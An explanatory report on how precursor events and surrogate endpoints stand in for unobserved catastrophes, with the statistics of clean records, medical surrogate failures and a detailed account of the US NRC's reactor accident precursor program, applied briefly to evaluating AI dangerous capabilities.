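# Precursor events and surrogate endpoints as substitutes for observed catastrophe

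## Why some dangers are judged by substitutes for the outcome

People use precursor events and surrogate endpoints as evidence when they cannot observe the event they care about or cannot wait for it. A precursor event is a partial failure, such as a reactor pump that does not start, that forms one step toward a disaster but stops short of it. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that medical researchers use instead of counting strokes and deaths. Nuclear regulators, aviation investigators and drug regulators have relied on such substitutes for decades, with some successes and some serious failures. AI developers and governments now face a similar problem when they judge whether an AI model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, because they have no such attack to check their judgment against.

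People usually judge inspectors by outcomes. If a surveyor passes a hundred roofs and thirty leak within a year, clients learn that the inspections were poor. But suppose two inspectors each certify that a different chemical plant will not explode, and one has done the work properly while the other has missed a cracked valve. Explosions are rare even at plants with cracked valves, so the two certificates may look equally good for decades.

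*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models cover have not occurred, and the near misses that could stand in for them are poorly documented. A model cannot be shown to be valid until it is checked against outcomes, and these models are meant to prevent the outcomes needed for that check. Medicine has a milder version of the problem. Patients' deaths can be counted, but DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that this takes many patients, years of follow-up and a lot of money.

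### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | The event that matters in itself, such as core damage in a reactor, a collision, a death or a mass-casualty attack | A kitchen fire kills someone |
| Precursor | An observed event that forms part of a path to the final outcome but stopped short of it | A pan of oil starts to smoke on an unattended hob |
| Near miss | A precursor in which little or nothing but chance or a last defence prevented the final outcome | The oil catches fire while the family sleeps, and a passing neighbour happens to see it |
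| Surrogate endpoint | A measurement that replaces the final outcome when people judge whether an intervention works | A fire service judges its safety campaign by the number of homes with smoke alarms |
| Dangerous-capability assessment | A test or judgement of whether an AI model could give serious help with a severe harm, or carry it out itself | A locksmith checks whether a lock-picking manual is good enough to open a real safe |
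| Uplift | How much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available resources | Beginners open six locks in ten with the manual, and four in ten with what they find in a library |
| Safeguard | A measure that blocks or limits harmful use or conduct of an AI model without removing the underlying ability | The shop sells the manual only to licensed locksmiths, and its contents stay the same |
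| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable an observation is if a danger is real than if it is not | A smoke alarm sounds in 90% of kitchen fires and on 3% of evenings without one, a ratio of 30 |

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which brought together the aerospace, aviation, chemical, health care and nuclear industries, defines "precursor" broadly to include conditions as well as events. The academy's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written to guide participants in the workshop, limits the term to events in the accident chain, so that they could discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without treating the organisation as one. The narrow definition is better for weighing evidence, because careless management cannot be counted and may make many accidents more likely without being a step in any particular one.

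A dangerous-capability assessment measures only part of what determines risk. Jackson and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target is defended. An uplift study gets closer to measuring risk. In a typical design, researchers give novice hackers unrestricted access to a model, set them a challenge and measure how much the model helps them.

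### How much a clean record is worth

When a disaster has never happened, the obvious evidence for safety is that it has never happened. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how strong that evidence is. If an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials and never occurs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. The chance of seeing no event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very nearly 3/*n* for *n* above about 30 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If *p* were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been more than 95%.

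Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons' published series of keyhole operations. None of the series contained a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death, yet the upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the equivalent figures for software tests. It takes 29 trials without a failure to put the failure rate below 0.1, 299 to put it below 0.01, and 2,995 to put it below 0.001, so each tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many trials.

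The same reasoning applies to disasters that have no natural "trials", only years in which they might have happened. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, and the expected number over a period is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. James Hanley, who helped to introduce the rule of three, explains in his course notes on *intensity rates* (2015) that the bound on a rate is the bound on the count divided by the time observed. *T* years without an event are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*T* a year, so ten years without a disaster are compatible with an average of one every three or four years.

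Suppose an inspectorate certifies 200 dams of a new design and puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 per dam per year. If no dam fails in the first five years, the record covers 1,000 dam-years, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the annual failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, thirty times the certified figure. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 dam-years without a failure, or 150 years with the same 200 dams.

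If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the inspectorate's figure, the chance of five quiet years is e^(−1), or 37%. If the inspectorate was right, the chance is e^(−0.1), or 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.37 divided by 0.90, or 0.41. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates would still put a 29% probability on the dams being ten times as dangerous as certified.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. A test that produces no harmful answers is strong evidence against common harms but very weak evidence against rare ones. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 compared with 1 in 2,000 is 0.77, which is little reason to favor the lower rate. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is about 0.07,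 which is strong evidence for the lower rate.

More prompts are one remedy, but Kaur finds that using tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones takes fewer resources. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio, dangerous to safe, of one ninth. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure is no evidence either way. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm is reassuring only if its battery works.

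The rule of three is easy to misuse because it gives a worst-case bound, which is a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who use such bounds to be "conservative" can make worse decisions, and that they should instead state openly what else they know about the risk. Engineers with good reason to think a dam is sound need not act as though its failure rate were 3 in 1,000 after five years without a failure.

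The bound can also understate the risk. It assumes independent trials under real operating conditions, but 200 dams on one river system may all face the same flood. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Some published AI results can't be used to calculate a bound at all, because they report a rate of 0% with no denominator or rounding rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) observes that such a rate does not establish that the count was zero.

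### Predicting a disaster and judging a remedy

Precursors are much more common than disasters, so engineers can use them to estimate risk even when no disaster has been recorded. Suppose a dam can fail only if a spillway gate jams, a flood arrives before the crew can free it, and the emergency outlet does not open. In 1,000 dam-years, operators record no failures but 20 jammed gates, a rate of 1 jam per 50 dam-years. If engineers calculate that 1 jam in 200 leads to failure, the estimated failure rate through this path is 1 in 10,000 per dam-year.

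The National Academy of Engineering committee also saw precursor data as a way to find errors in risk models. If a model assumes that two failures are independent when they share a cause, precursors involving both will occur more often than the model predicts, and engineers can correct it before an accident happens. The Concorde crash of 2000 and the Paddington rail crash of 1999 also give some support to the use of precursors, because both followed near misses that involved some of the same events.

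A surrogate endpoint, by contrast, is used to judge whether an intervention makes the final outcome less likely. A measurement can predict the outcome very well and still be unreliable for this purpose. For example, an oil warning light on a car's dashboard predicts engine failure quite well, but removing the bulb turns off the light without changing the condition of the engine.

Medical regulators use separate terms for measurements that predict an outcome and measurements that substitute for it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the main US drug regulator and the US medical research agency, uses "prognostic biomarker" for a measurement that identifies how likely a patient is to suffer an event. A surrogate endpoint has to do more than predict risk, because it replaces a direct measure of how a patient "feels,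 functions, or survives" in a treatment trial. The glossary grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A "candidate" is still under evaluation, a "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a "validated" one has strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit.

The statisticians Fleming and DeMets write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome. DeMets adds in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effects on that outcome. This condition is hard to meet because a drug may improve the measurement as intended but also do damage through an off-target effect that the measurement misses.

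Hormone replacement therapy after the menopause, for example, lowers cholesterol. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed that the therapy would protect the heart. But a randomised trial against placebo found more cardiac events among the women who took it. Cholesterol still predicted heart disease, but it was a poor guide to this treatment's effect. In a starker case, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased the number of deaths.

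Precursor counts have the same problem when people use them to judge a remedy. Suppose the inspectorate starts fining operators for jammed gates, and the number of recorded jams falls by half. The operators may be maintaining the gates better, or they may have stopped recording the jams. The count gave a decent estimate of the danger last year, but it cannot show whether the fines have reduced that danger. Kaur borrows from medicine the condition that a test result must predict the real outcome in the population of interest. Meeting that condition is enough for a test that estimates how dangerous an AI model is. A developer who changes the model and then cites an improved score as proof that the change worked must also meet DeMets's stricter condition.

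### Three questions for any substitute

The usefulness of a precursor or surrogate depends on whether it lies on the path to the outcome, whether the probability of the remaining steps is known, and whether the record is complete.

Whether an event is a step towards catastrophe is often clear only in hindsight. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that even after a detailed investigation of a single accident, it can be hard to tell a precursor from a coincidence. Her clearest example of success comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential NASA scheme through which American pilots report dangerous incidents. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, although they were following at the prescribed distance. The analysts had identified a real precursor, but their findings did not reach the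 right officials at the aviation regulator, which took no corrective action until after several accidents.

People can recognize an event as a precursor only if they have thought of how it could lead to a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Precursors can inform estimates for the second group. If nobody has imagined a catastrophe, an early warning of it may be recorded as an unexplained anomaly.

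Estimating risk from a count of precursors requires the probability that the remaining steps will follow. In the dam example this was 1 in 200, and if the true figure is 1 in 20, the dams are ten times as dangerous. American nuclear regulators calculate this probability for individual equipment failures, using detailed models of each reactor. An AI-assisted attack is harder to model because attackers and defenders adapt to each other and the steps are unlikely to be independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, but most current risk models treat such abilities as unrelated. Assuming independence can cause a large error. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent. Without that assumption, *R-BED* gives only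 a range for the figure, from zero to one in ten.

How complete the records are depends on who reports, why they report, and what the rules tell them to report. Pilots who report a possible infraction to the NASA scheme receive limited protection from punishment, which encourages reports, and some report even when they have nothing to gain. Tamuz warns that because the scheme is voluntary, a change in the number of reports is not a reliable sign of a change in safety. The National Academy of Engineering committee found that a high reporting threshold misses significant events, especially unexpected ones, while a low threshold can overwhelm analysts with false alarms. It doubted that a reportable precursor can be precisely defined for a new technology. AI records have a more basic gap. According to Jackson and colleagues, public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record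 whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

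## How US nuclear regulators score equipment failures as steps toward core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, has run its Accident Sequence Precursor program since 1979. Its analysts take the equipment failures and emergency shutdowns that plant operators report and estimate how likely each one was to lead to core damage. A reactor core needs cooling even after the nuclear reaction has stopped, because the fuel keeps giving off heat. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, so most of the accident paths the analysts study are ways for a plant to lose its cooling.

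### Origins of the program

In 1975 the NRC completed the Reactor Safety Study, the first to calculate the risk of a severe accident at commercial nuclear plants from the probabilities of the separate failures that could cause one. The NRC then asked a group known as the Lewis Committee to review the study. The committee's 1978 report recommended that the NRC make more use of operating records. It wanted analysts to apply the study's methods to significant precursors as they occurred, and other experts to review the results.

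In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC set up the precursor program that summer, and in January 1980 an official inquiry into the accident concluded that the NRC and the industry had to study operating experience systematically. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, thinks the program started at an unfortunate time. The NRC urgently wanted to know whether other plants had come close to the same accident, so the program concentrated on scoring past events one at a time. It gave less attention to which kinds of precursor happen most often, although that would have helped show where plants were weakest.

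The program's first report, published in 1982, covered the years 1969 to 1979. Reviewers examined about 19,400 event reports and selected 169 precursors, using written criteria and their own judgment. Analysts first applied a numerical cutoff of one in a million to the events of 1987, and only 33 of that year's 63 precursors met it.

### Two scores and three thresholds

The choice of score depends on whether there was an initiating event, a disturbance such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of outside power that makes the plant rely on its safety equipment. If there was one, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP). NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes this as the probability of core damage given the disturbance and whatever equipment was out of order.

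If equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP). This is the extra risk over the whole period in which the equipment could not have done its job:

ΔCDP ≈ (rate of core damage with the equipment out of order − normal rate) × time out of order

If a reactor shut down while equipment was already out of order, analysts calculate both scores and keep the higher one.

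An event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. At 10⁻⁴ the NRC calls it an important precursor, and at 10⁻³ a significant one, which it reports to Congress. NRC inspectors grade faults at a plant on a similar, colour-coded scale. According to the NRC web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, green means a score below 10⁻⁶, white means 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red means anything higher.

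The NRC uses a threshold above 10⁻⁶ for initiating events at some plants. This keeps ordinary emergency shutdowns, which carry a small risk even when all the safety equipment works, from filling the list of precursors. The NRC calculates each plant's CCDP for a permanent loss of the main feedwater and the condenser, which normally carry away the reactor's heat, and uses that figure as the threshold if it is above 10⁻⁶.

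This rule can exclude one event and count another with a lower score. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the event a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the plant's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at the South Texas 1 reactor that July did count, with a score of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The annual number of precursors therefore doesn't quite measure how many events exceeded a fixed level of risk.

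### Reports, screening and first review

The process starts with licensee event reports, which federal regulations require plant operators to send the NRC when a plant departs from the terms of its licence or when a safety function fails or deteriorates. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because NRC inspectors permanently stationed at the plants would notice an omission, and the penalties are severe.

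Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, screens the reports for the NRC and removes about 85% of them. It keeps a report that describes an emergency shutdown with complications, such as control rods that did not insert, or a serious initiating event, such as a coolant leak. It also keeps a report if a safety system failed, if the operator calculated a score of at least 10⁻⁶, or if the reviewers judge from experience that the event could have led to core damage.

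An NRC analyst then looks at each remaining report and often needs only a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions to rule it out. Three cases from 2024 show the usual grounds:

- At Dresden 2 in Illinois, technicians found a pocket of air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. A later evaluation found that the system would still have worked, so the plant had not lost a safety function.
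- At Hatch 2 in Georgia, a false signal disabled the same type of system for about four hours. The plant's operating rules allow 14 days for repairs.
- At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one half of a cooling system while the other half was in maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and inspectors graded the error green.

The program often adopts the inspectors' grade, as it did at Watts Bar, to avoid repeating their work. It cannot use that grade when the reactor shut down or when separate faults overlapped, because inspectors grade each failing by the operator separately. The precursor program covers everything that was out of order, including equipment in routine maintenance. Over the ten years to 2024, about half of all precursors came from inspectors' findings and the rest from the program's own analyses.

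### A worked event tree

For the events that remain, analysts adapt the NRC's computer model of the plant to match what happened. The model combines event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches wherever a safety function could work or fail, until each path ends with the core either safe or damaged. A fault tree starts with the failure of one function and traces the combinations of broken parts that could cause it, which gives the event tree's branch probabilities.

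Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators, A and B, and a storm cuts off its outside power while A is in maintenance. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The analyst gives the loss of power and the absence of A a probability of 1, because both happened, and then works through what else could have gone wrong:

- Generator B has a 4% chance of failing. The fault tree combines a 1% chance that it does not start, a 2.5% chance that it stops too early and a 0.5% chance that its output breaker does not close.
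- If B fails, a pump driven by the plant's own steam can still cool the reactor while the batteries last. The pump has a 5% chance of failing.
- If the steam-driven pump works, the crew has several hours to restore power and a 5% chance of not managing it. If the pump fails, the crew has about an hour and a 50% chance of not managing it.
- If B works, there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance that the cooling fails for some other reason.

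| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B works, but the cooling fails anyway | 0.96 × 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| B fails, the steam-driven pump works, and the crew does not restore power before the batteries run down | 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.0019 |
| B fails, the steam-driven pump fails, and the crew does not restore power within the hour | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| CCDP | Sum of the three paths | 0.0030 |

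The score of 3 × 10⁻³ makes this a significant precursor. The NRC gave a similar score, 2 × 10⁻³, to a real event in February 1996 at Catawba 2 in South Carolina, where transformer faults during a storm cut off outside power while an emergency generator was out of service for maintenance.

If generator A had been available, with its own 4% chance of failing, the probability of both generators failing would have been 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. The CCDP would then have been 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, about one fourteenth of the actual score. This assumes the generators fail independently. If a shared cause such as contaminated fuel made B fail in 10% of the cases in which A failed, the score would have been 3.9 × 10⁻⁴.

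### Recovery by operators and independent review

Analysts first score an event as though the crew could not repair or replace anything, then adjust for what the crew could have done. In the example, the first estimate would be 4 × 10⁻², because every failure of generator B would lead to core damage. Allowing for the crew's efforts to restore power makes the score about 13 times lower.

The NRC limits how much credit analysts can give for a crew's efforts to recover from an equipment failure. A plant operator that argues its crew could have used a backup system must show that the system and a written procedure for it existed at the time, and that the crew had trained on it and would have had enough time to use it. The operator must also consider whether the work would have taken people away from other repairs. The NRC gives no credit for equipment the plant installed afterwards.

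These rules keep analysts from relying on wishful thinking, but the resulting probability is still imprecise. Engineers can test a pump every month, but crews very rarely face a real loss of all power, so their chance of failure is harder to estimate. If the crew in the example had a 10% rather than a 5% chance of failing to restore power before the batteries ran down, the score would rise from 3.0 × 10⁻³ to 4.9 × 10⁻³. Analysts are expected to recalculate the score with different assumptions where they can, to see how much the uncertain ones affect it.

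A second analyst and the head of the branch check every evaluation, and senior managers also check those that exceed the threshold. The plant's operator then has 30 days to comment. Operators can use the NRC's model of their plant to rerun the calculation and dispute particular assumptions. Until 2024, the NRC sent analyses out for comment only if the score was at least 10⁻⁴.

### Hidden faults and overlapping failures

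Now suppose no storm arrives. Technicians test generator A, find that it does not start, and work out that it has been broken for 30 days. If the plant loses outside power an average of once every 40 years, the chance of a loss during those 30 days was about 0.00205. The broken generator would have raised the probability of core damage after such a loss by 0.00278, from 0.00022 to 0.0030. The ΔCDP is the product of 0.00205 and 0.00278, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶.

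The fault still counts as a precursor, but its score is about 500 times lower than the storm's. The plant was short of one generator in both cases, and the scores differ because outside power happened to fail in the storm. A CCDP therefore depends partly on luck and would be a poor basis for comparing how well two plants maintain their generators.

Many faults show up only in tests, so two can overlap for weeks before anyone notices. The NRC calls these overlaps "windowed events". NRC guidance gives the example of a generator that fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken since the previous test. For five days of that month, the other generator was in planned maintenance, so the plant had no working generator.

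With the numbers used above, a loss of outside power during those five days would have had a 7.25% chance of ending in core damage. Analysts score the five days and the other 25 days separately and add the results. The five days contribute 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the other 25 days 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, about five times what the score would have been without the overlap.

Analysts also have to avoid counting maintenance twice. The NRC's models already include a probability of about 1.5% that a generator is in maintenance, or about 32 hours in three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for 15 hours of that time, the standard model already covers the overlap. If one was broken for 15 days and the other was in maintenance for seven of them, analysts have to model the overlap explicitly.

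However, analysts can miss overlaps altogether. Operators do not usually have to file a report when one of several duplicate pieces of equipment fails, so a search of the reports will not find such failures. Analysts partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to NRC staff who follow the plants. They look back no more than a year. If a later report reveals an overlap, they do not redo the finished analysis, but they may consider the overlap when they analyse the later report.

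### Results from 2015 to 2024

In 2024 the program received 165 event reports. Screening removed 141, and the other 24 yielded nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a generator failure at Waterford, for which the operator had not filed an event report. Nine of the ten scored between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the NRC had not settled the score for Waterford when it published the results.

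Six of the ten involved emergency generators or the equipment that serves them, and these faults had lasted 93 to 274 days. The program recorded 16 generator precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the highest three-year total in its history.

The program found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. Only two were important precursors, both losses of outside power, but they account for about 65% of the summed risk. Their average risk was about 67 times that of the other 72. The count is therefore a poor measure of total risk, and the NRC publishes an index of summed risk alongside it.

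Neither the count nor the index shows a statistically significant trend over the decade. NRC staff conclude that operators' risk management and the agency's oversight remain effective. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a test based on 74 events, two of which dominate the risk, could easily miss a moderate increase. The increase in generator failures, for example, is not statistically significant.

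The longer record gives better evidence of improvement, although its interpretation is disputed. Sattison warned in 2004 that the program had changed its selection rules and models too often for its reports to show an overall trend in risk. In a more recent program description, the NRC nevertheless reports a significant fall in precursors between 1969 and 2023 and interprets it as a sign that plants have become much safer. The NRC acknowledges that the early criteria missed some failures, which makes the old counts too low, and that simpler calculations before 1992 may have exaggerated some scores.

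Sattison's tables show 61 events with scores of at least 10⁻⁴ from 1987 to 1996, compared with two from 2015 to 2024. Much of the drop came in the early 1990s, when analysts began to account for additional backup equipment and then introduced more detailed models. Some of the drop may therefore reflect these changes in method, but only a very large bias could explain all of it.

The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. The NRC (2026) also published a notice that day stating that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 had met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

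### What the method depends on

The calculation can cover only accident paths that engineers have already modelled. Sattison argues that a precursor program needs a mature body of risk assessment, and that a noteworthy event with no place in the models suggests the models may be inadequate. The program's first event trees covered just four initiating events, and analysts had to build new trees for some of the others. In 1990 they scored 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because analysing them was impractical or they lacked the information. By 1997 no events fell into that group.

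The NRC's models did not all include earthquakes until the end of 2017, or high winds until 2020, and most still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant. Analysts have to judge those risks from other studies. Fire is a serious omission, since a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama has the highest score, 0.4, on the NRC's list of significant precursors.

The method also needs data on how often components fail. The first analysts estimated failure probabilities by dividing the number of observed failures by the number of times that plants had tested or used the equipment. They pooled records from many plants because a single plant has too few failures of each kind for a reliable estimate. These estimates were possible because reactors use similar pumps, valves and generators, which operators test repeatedly. However, averaging over different designs can hide a weakness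 in one of them. The program began with one set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types, later grouped similar plants into classes, and by 1994 had 75 plant-specific models covering more than 100 reactors.

The program depends on compulsory reporting and inspectors who can check the reports. Sattison considers the nuclear industry uniquely well placed to start such a program because the law already required the reports. But the generator failure at Waterford showed that reports alone are not enough. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC reduced inspection hours in 2025 by telling inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure. It then reviewed precursor events and other data before approving further changes to its inspections in 2026. With fewer checks,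 inspectors may find fewer faults like the one at Waterford, so the number of recorded precursors could fall even if the plants are no safer.

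## How nuclear precursor scores compare with actual accidents

Analysts can check precursor scores by adding up many of them across a fleet of reactors and comparing the sum, which is the expected number of accidents, with the number that happened. They cannot check the score of a single precursor, because the core was either damaged or it was not.

### Turning scores into an accident rate

The simplest estimate is:

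accident rate ≈ sum of CCDPs ÷ reactor-years

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If a fleet has 40 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years and their scores average 0.005, the scores add up to 0.2 accidents, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that an ordinary risk model adds up hypothetical accident paths, weighted by their probabilities, while the precursor estimate starts from the faults and disturbances that plants actually had.

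The sum can count the same risk twice. Suppose each plant has one emergency generator, which is broken 4% of the time, and loses outside power once in 40 years on average. The core is damaged whenever the plant loses outside power while the generator is broken. In 1,000 reactor-years, there are about 25 losses of power, and the generator should be broken during one of them, so the expected number of accidents is 1.

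An analyst who scores each loss of power at 0.04 gets the correct total of 1. An analyst who instead scores the 40 years of generator outage also gets 1, because each year has a 1 in 40 chance of a power loss. Adding the two totals gives 2, which counts the same coincidence of power loss and broken generators twice.

Real accidents create a similar problem. If one of the 25 power losses damages a core and the analyst gives it a score of 1, the total becomes 1 + (24 × 0.04), or 1.96, instead of 1. The accident should be scored 0.04 like the other power losses, because the same circumstances would usually have ended harmlessly. Wheatley and colleagues make this point about Three Mile Island, where a valve that stuck open could have closed.

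*Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the plain sum with alternative estimators by Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson, using American precursors from 1990 to 1993. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several estimators on simulated data. Simulation has an advantage over real records because researchers set the true accident rate and can measure each estimator's error against it.

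### The 1982 estimate and its critics

In the precursor program's first report, contractors J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka estimated the rate of severe core damage in 1969–1979 at between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years. Purple (1982), an NRC official, sent the results to the boards that were ruling on new reactor licences. In his covering memo, *Board Notification*, he warned that the estimate was much higher than those of past studies and was not the NRC's own position. He added that changes the NRC had already ordered should remove about 85% of the risk.

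Minarick and Kukielka's employer then asked another team of its staff to review the work. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, list the 26 highest scores, which add up to about 1.9. Dividing by the 432 reactor-years in the study gives 4.4 × 10⁻³, close to the top of the published range. Three events supply 87% of that sum:

- The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 has a score of 1.
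- The Browns Ferry cable fire of 1975 has a score of 0.4.
- A failure of instruments at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 has a score of 0.25.

The published estimate was more careful than this simple addition. Minarick and Kukielka summed only events in which something had disturbed the plant, and corrected approximately for double counting. But they still counted Three Mile Island as a full accident, which accounts for about half of their estimate. One accident in 432 reactor-years is by itself a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, the same figure Sattison gives for the whole period.

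A single accident is weak evidence about a rate. The 95% confidence interval for one accident in 432 reactor-years runs from about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻² per reactor-year. The study's estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high, according to its preface. Basin and colleagues concluded that the estimate was useful for following trends but not as an absolute rate, and that it could not predict future accidents because plants had since fixed many of the faults.

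The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, disputed the individual scores. It cut Browns Ferry from 0.39 to less than 0.0036, and Rancho Seco from 0.25 to less than 0.00036. Most of the disagreement over Browns Ferry came from three judgments about the reactor's cooling:

| Function | Probability of loss, 1982 study | Probability of loss, industry review |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping in water at high pressure | 1.0 | 0.05 |
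| Lowering the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Pumping in water at low pressure | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The core is damaged if the high-pressure supply fails and the crew then loses either of the other two functions. The industry's figures give 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035. The same calculation with the study's figures gives 0.33, which is most of the study's score. Both teams used similar event trees, so the hundredfold difference came almost entirely from their different opinions about what the crew could have kept working or restored.

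Three Mile Island provides a rough test of the study's scores against the industry's. Excluding that accident, the study's highest scores add up to about 0.9 expected accidents, or a 59% chance of at least one. The industry's scores add up to about 0.03, or a 3% chance. An accident was therefore about 20 times as likely under the study's scores as under the industry's. This evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests, because the analysts chose their scores after the accident and most of the 0.9 comes from Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco.

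For 1980–1981, the program's estimate fell to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Sattison reports that analysts found 58 precursors, but that these events carried less risk. He attributes this to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. The estimate fell partly because there was no second accident like Three Mile Island. But even without the three largest events from the earlier period, the other 23 on Basin and colleagues' list give 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the later rate. The program also used the same selection criteria for both periods, so this comparison is fairer than most comparisons between later reports.

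### Three Mile Island as a test of the ranking

A useful ranking should put the events most like the next accident near the top. At Three Mile Island, the plant lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open, letting coolant escape. According to Corcoran's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), the operators did not recognise the symptoms of the open valve and reduced the flow of replacement water when the reactor was short of coolant.

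Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a feedwater valve. A relief valve of the same kind as the one at Three Mile Island opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC gives this event a score of 10⁻³, the lowest that qualifies as a significant precursor. Its list contains 36 significant precursors from before the Three Mile Island accident, and 29 of them have higher scores:

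| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, March 1975: fire disables the emergency cooling systems | 4 × 10⁻¹ |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978: instruments fail and a steam generator boils dry | 3 × 10⁻¹ |
| Davis-Besse, December 1977: both emergency feedwater pumps fail a test | 3 × 10⁻² |
| Three Mile Island 2, April 1978: steam relief valves close late after a shutdown | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977: relief valve sticks open | 1 × 10⁻³ |

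Analysts assigned all these scores after the accident, when they already knew what had happened, yet the event that most resembled it still tied for last. The ranking partly succeeded with Rancho Seco. Operators there were slow to restore cooling because faulty instruments showed enough water in the steam generator, so the high score did draw attention to an event in which the crew misunderstood the plant's condition.

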